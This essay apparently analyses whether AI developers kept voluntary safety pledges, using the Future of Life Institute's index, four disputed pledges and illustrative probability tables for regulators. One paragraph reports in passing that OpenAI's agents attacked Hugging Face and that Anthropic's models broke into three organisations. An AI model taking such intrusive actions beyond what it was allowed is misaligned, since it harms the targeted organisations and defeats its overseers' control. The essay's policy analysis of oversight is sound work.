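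The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies on their safety practices in general, not on whether they kept their promises. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so a company could do badly on it without having broken any promise.

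The institute also says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A developer that lied convincingly would therefore get a better grade than one that admitted its faults. The graders can use news reports to correct some of this, which is an advantage over the White House study, but journalists cannot see most of what the graders need to know.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. It also found that leaders' reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed so much from the companies' commercial conduct and lobbying that the institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments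 had a durable replacement.

The same companies were also adding to their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta described its methods for identifying risks in more detail. The developers expanded the parts of their frameworks that mainly require analysis and weakened the part that could require them to stop. This is what one would expect if competition had given them more to lose by stopping, whether or not they were sincere when they first promised to stop.

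In July, soon after the grading, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. These two developers had the highest grades, and OpenAI had just come first in risk assessment. Both run some of the most capable agents and disclose more of what goes wrong, so the incidents do not show that low-graded developers are safer. But a good grade for testing did not mean that the tests were safe. The institute had already advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before models are widely used inside the company, instead of afterwards.

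### Four pledges

Averages across dozens of indicators don't show what happened to individual pledges. A pledge counts as kept if the developer did what it promised when the time came, and as broken if it did not. It counts as openly revised if the developer publicly changed it before having to act on it. A developer that rewrites a pledge after the time to act has come has broken it, even if it announces the change. If the wording or the evidence doesn't establish which category applies, the outcome is undeterminable.

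| Pledge | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power for superalignment (2023) | Undeterminable | OpenAI never said how to count the 20%, and the four years run until July 2027 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Openly revised (February 2026) | Anthropic published a weaker promise, and there is no public proof that it already had to pause |
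| OpenAI's promised safeguards for high-risk models | Openly revised (April 2025) | OpenAI published a clause that lets it adjust them if a rival releases a risky model |
| Prompt notification, in the case of Australia's Medicare breach | Undeterminable | A delay breaks a promise only if the deadline and the date of discovery are clear |

OpenAI's 2023 announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, not to one team. OpenAI could therefore count work that other teams did after it disbanded the Superalignment team. But the natural reading is that the team would get a steady share, and on that reading the testimony of its former members suggests that OpenAI broke the promise. A regulator can treat that as likely but not established. Suppose there was a 10% chance that half a dozen insiders would describe a shortage of computing power if OpenAI was keeping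 its promise, and a 60% chance if it was not. A regulator that started at even odds should then put the chance that OpenAI was keeping its promise at 14%.

In Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic openly replaced its earlier promise to pause with one that depends partly on competitors. That same month, it reported difficulty ruling out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have seen that the old promise was about to become a burden, or it may have learned that nobody could apply the old thresholds reliably.

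In April 2025, OpenAI revised its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to allow itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can easily check only whether OpenAI made an announcement. The other conditions depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement.

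Such clauses also make developers' promises depend on one another. Suppose three developers each promise strict safeguards unless a rival releases a similar model without them. If a fourth releases one, all three may relax their safeguards while still following their policies. The least careful developer therefore has a large influence on the others. A regulator that counted the three promises as independent protections would greatly overestimate the protection they provide.

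The length of the delay in notifying Australia of a breach involving Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, depends on the date it is measured from. A developer might notice strange activity on a Monday, confirm a breach on Friday and identify the victim a week later, and a promise to report "promptly" leaves unclear which date counts. The developer's logs could show when it knew of the breach, and a fixed deadline would make clear how long it had to report it. Even if the delay broke no promise, a regulator can count it against the developer, as it can a late safety report.

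These four pledges became well known because people argued about them, while routine promises that developers kept without difficulty attracted less attention. The four therefore cannot show how often developers keep their promises. However, none of them counts as clearly kept or broken, which shows how rarely a disputed pledge ends in a clear verdict.

### Whether developers should be free to revise

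Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has defended revising safety frameworks on the grounds that developers wrote the early ones before they knew which tests would work or which safeguards they would need, and intended to improve them with experience. He also argues that rigid frameworks create pressure to deny danger. If a company must stop work as soon as it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't.

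The pressure is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with AI. An employee deciding whether a model "substantially" helps with weapons could answer either way in good faith, and knows which answer the company would prefer. A developer with a more flexible promise can admit the danger and then discuss what to do about it.

A pledge does little to bind a developer that can rewrite it. Reviewers for the index described the weakened pause pledges as a moving goalpost and said the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies had retreated from promising to release new systems only with adequate safety measures (Future of Life Institute).

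Who is right depends partly on what happens after a developer admits danger. Of 100 dangerous models, for example, developers might admit the danger of 40 under a rigid promise and pause all 40, or admit the danger of 80 under a flexible promise but pause only 20. If nobody else can act on the admissions, the rigid promise is better because it stops 40 models instead of 20. If a regulator can stop every model that a developer admits is dangerous, the flexible promise is better because the regulator can stop 80 instead of 40. But developers would then have the same reason to deny danger as under the rigid promise, since an admission would again lead to a pause. The regulator would keep the advantage only if it could protect developers that report early, for instance by requiring repairs before it considers a ban.

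Karnofsky's argument more strongly supports separating the person who reports a danger from the person who decides how to respond than it supports letting the developer do both. Developers in the United States mostly still do both, so flexibility has a large downside there.

The direction of revisions also helps show why developers made them. If developers changed their frameworks only because they had learned more, some of the burdensome promises should have become stricter and others looser. The four leading developers in the index all loosened the same one. They might all have learned that a pause by a single company does little good while its rivals continue. That is a serious argument, but it is about competition and was already available when they first made the promise.

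A developer could keep its framework open to improvement but make it harder to escape by applying stricter terms at once and looser ones only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could still correct a bad threshold, but could not remove one that its current model was about to cross. An outside evaluator could check when the terms changed and when training began.

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they supported being able to slow or pause development, even though all three companies had weakened earlier pause pledges. The Future of Life Institute points out that these calls depended on several companies in several countries stopping together on the same verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to stop first, and the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

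### What a regulator may infer from each outcome

The table below uses invented numbers to show how often careful and careless developers end up with each outcome when a promise would be expensive to keep. The last column gives the chance that a developer with that outcome is careful, if the regulator started at 50%.

| Outcome | Careful developers | Careless developers | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the developer is careful |
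|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Broken | 5% | 25% | 0.2 | 17% |
| Openly revised | 25% | 30% | 0.8 | 45% |
| Undeterminable | 20% | 30% | 0.7 | 40% |

A kept promise deserves much credit only if breaking it would have been tempting. For example, Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and, according to the Future of Life Institute, lost the contract over its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money to maintain a limit, though it also won the company some public goodwill. It doesn't show that Anthropic can enforce its limits on customers. When an interviewer asked Amodei about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did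 not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

A broken promise is strong evidence against a developer, but the regulator should find out why the developer broke it. A developer that missed a deadline because its tests revealed a new fault may have acted carefully. One that released a model without the promised tests has a much weaker excuse. The regulator should also check whether the developer reported the breach itself or someone else discovered it.

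Open revision is close to neutral evidence on average because it combines very different cases. Suppose that 20% of careful developers revise with full reasons and well before the promise could affect a model, and another 5% revise late or without explanation, for a total of 25%. Among careless developers, suppose the figures are 10% and 20%. An early and well-explained revision then raises the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to 67%, while a late or unexplained one lowers it to 20%. Anthropic's revision in February falls between the two, because the company published it openly but did so when it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached the old thresholds.

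Once a developer revises a pledge, the regulator should stop relying on the old version, but it should not assume that the developer will now do the opposite. After weakening their earlier pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later in 2026, though mostly in response to serious incidents.

An outcome that can't be determined is the easiest to investigate further, because the regulator can ask the developer for the missing evidence in confidence. Suppose that 16 of the 20 careful developers in every hundred would hand over their records, but only 6 of the 30 careless ones would. Then, even before the regulator reads the records, a developer that agrees has a 73% chance of being careful, and one that refuses has a 14% chance. For the 20% pledge, the most useful record would be any document that shows how OpenAI meant to count the computing power.
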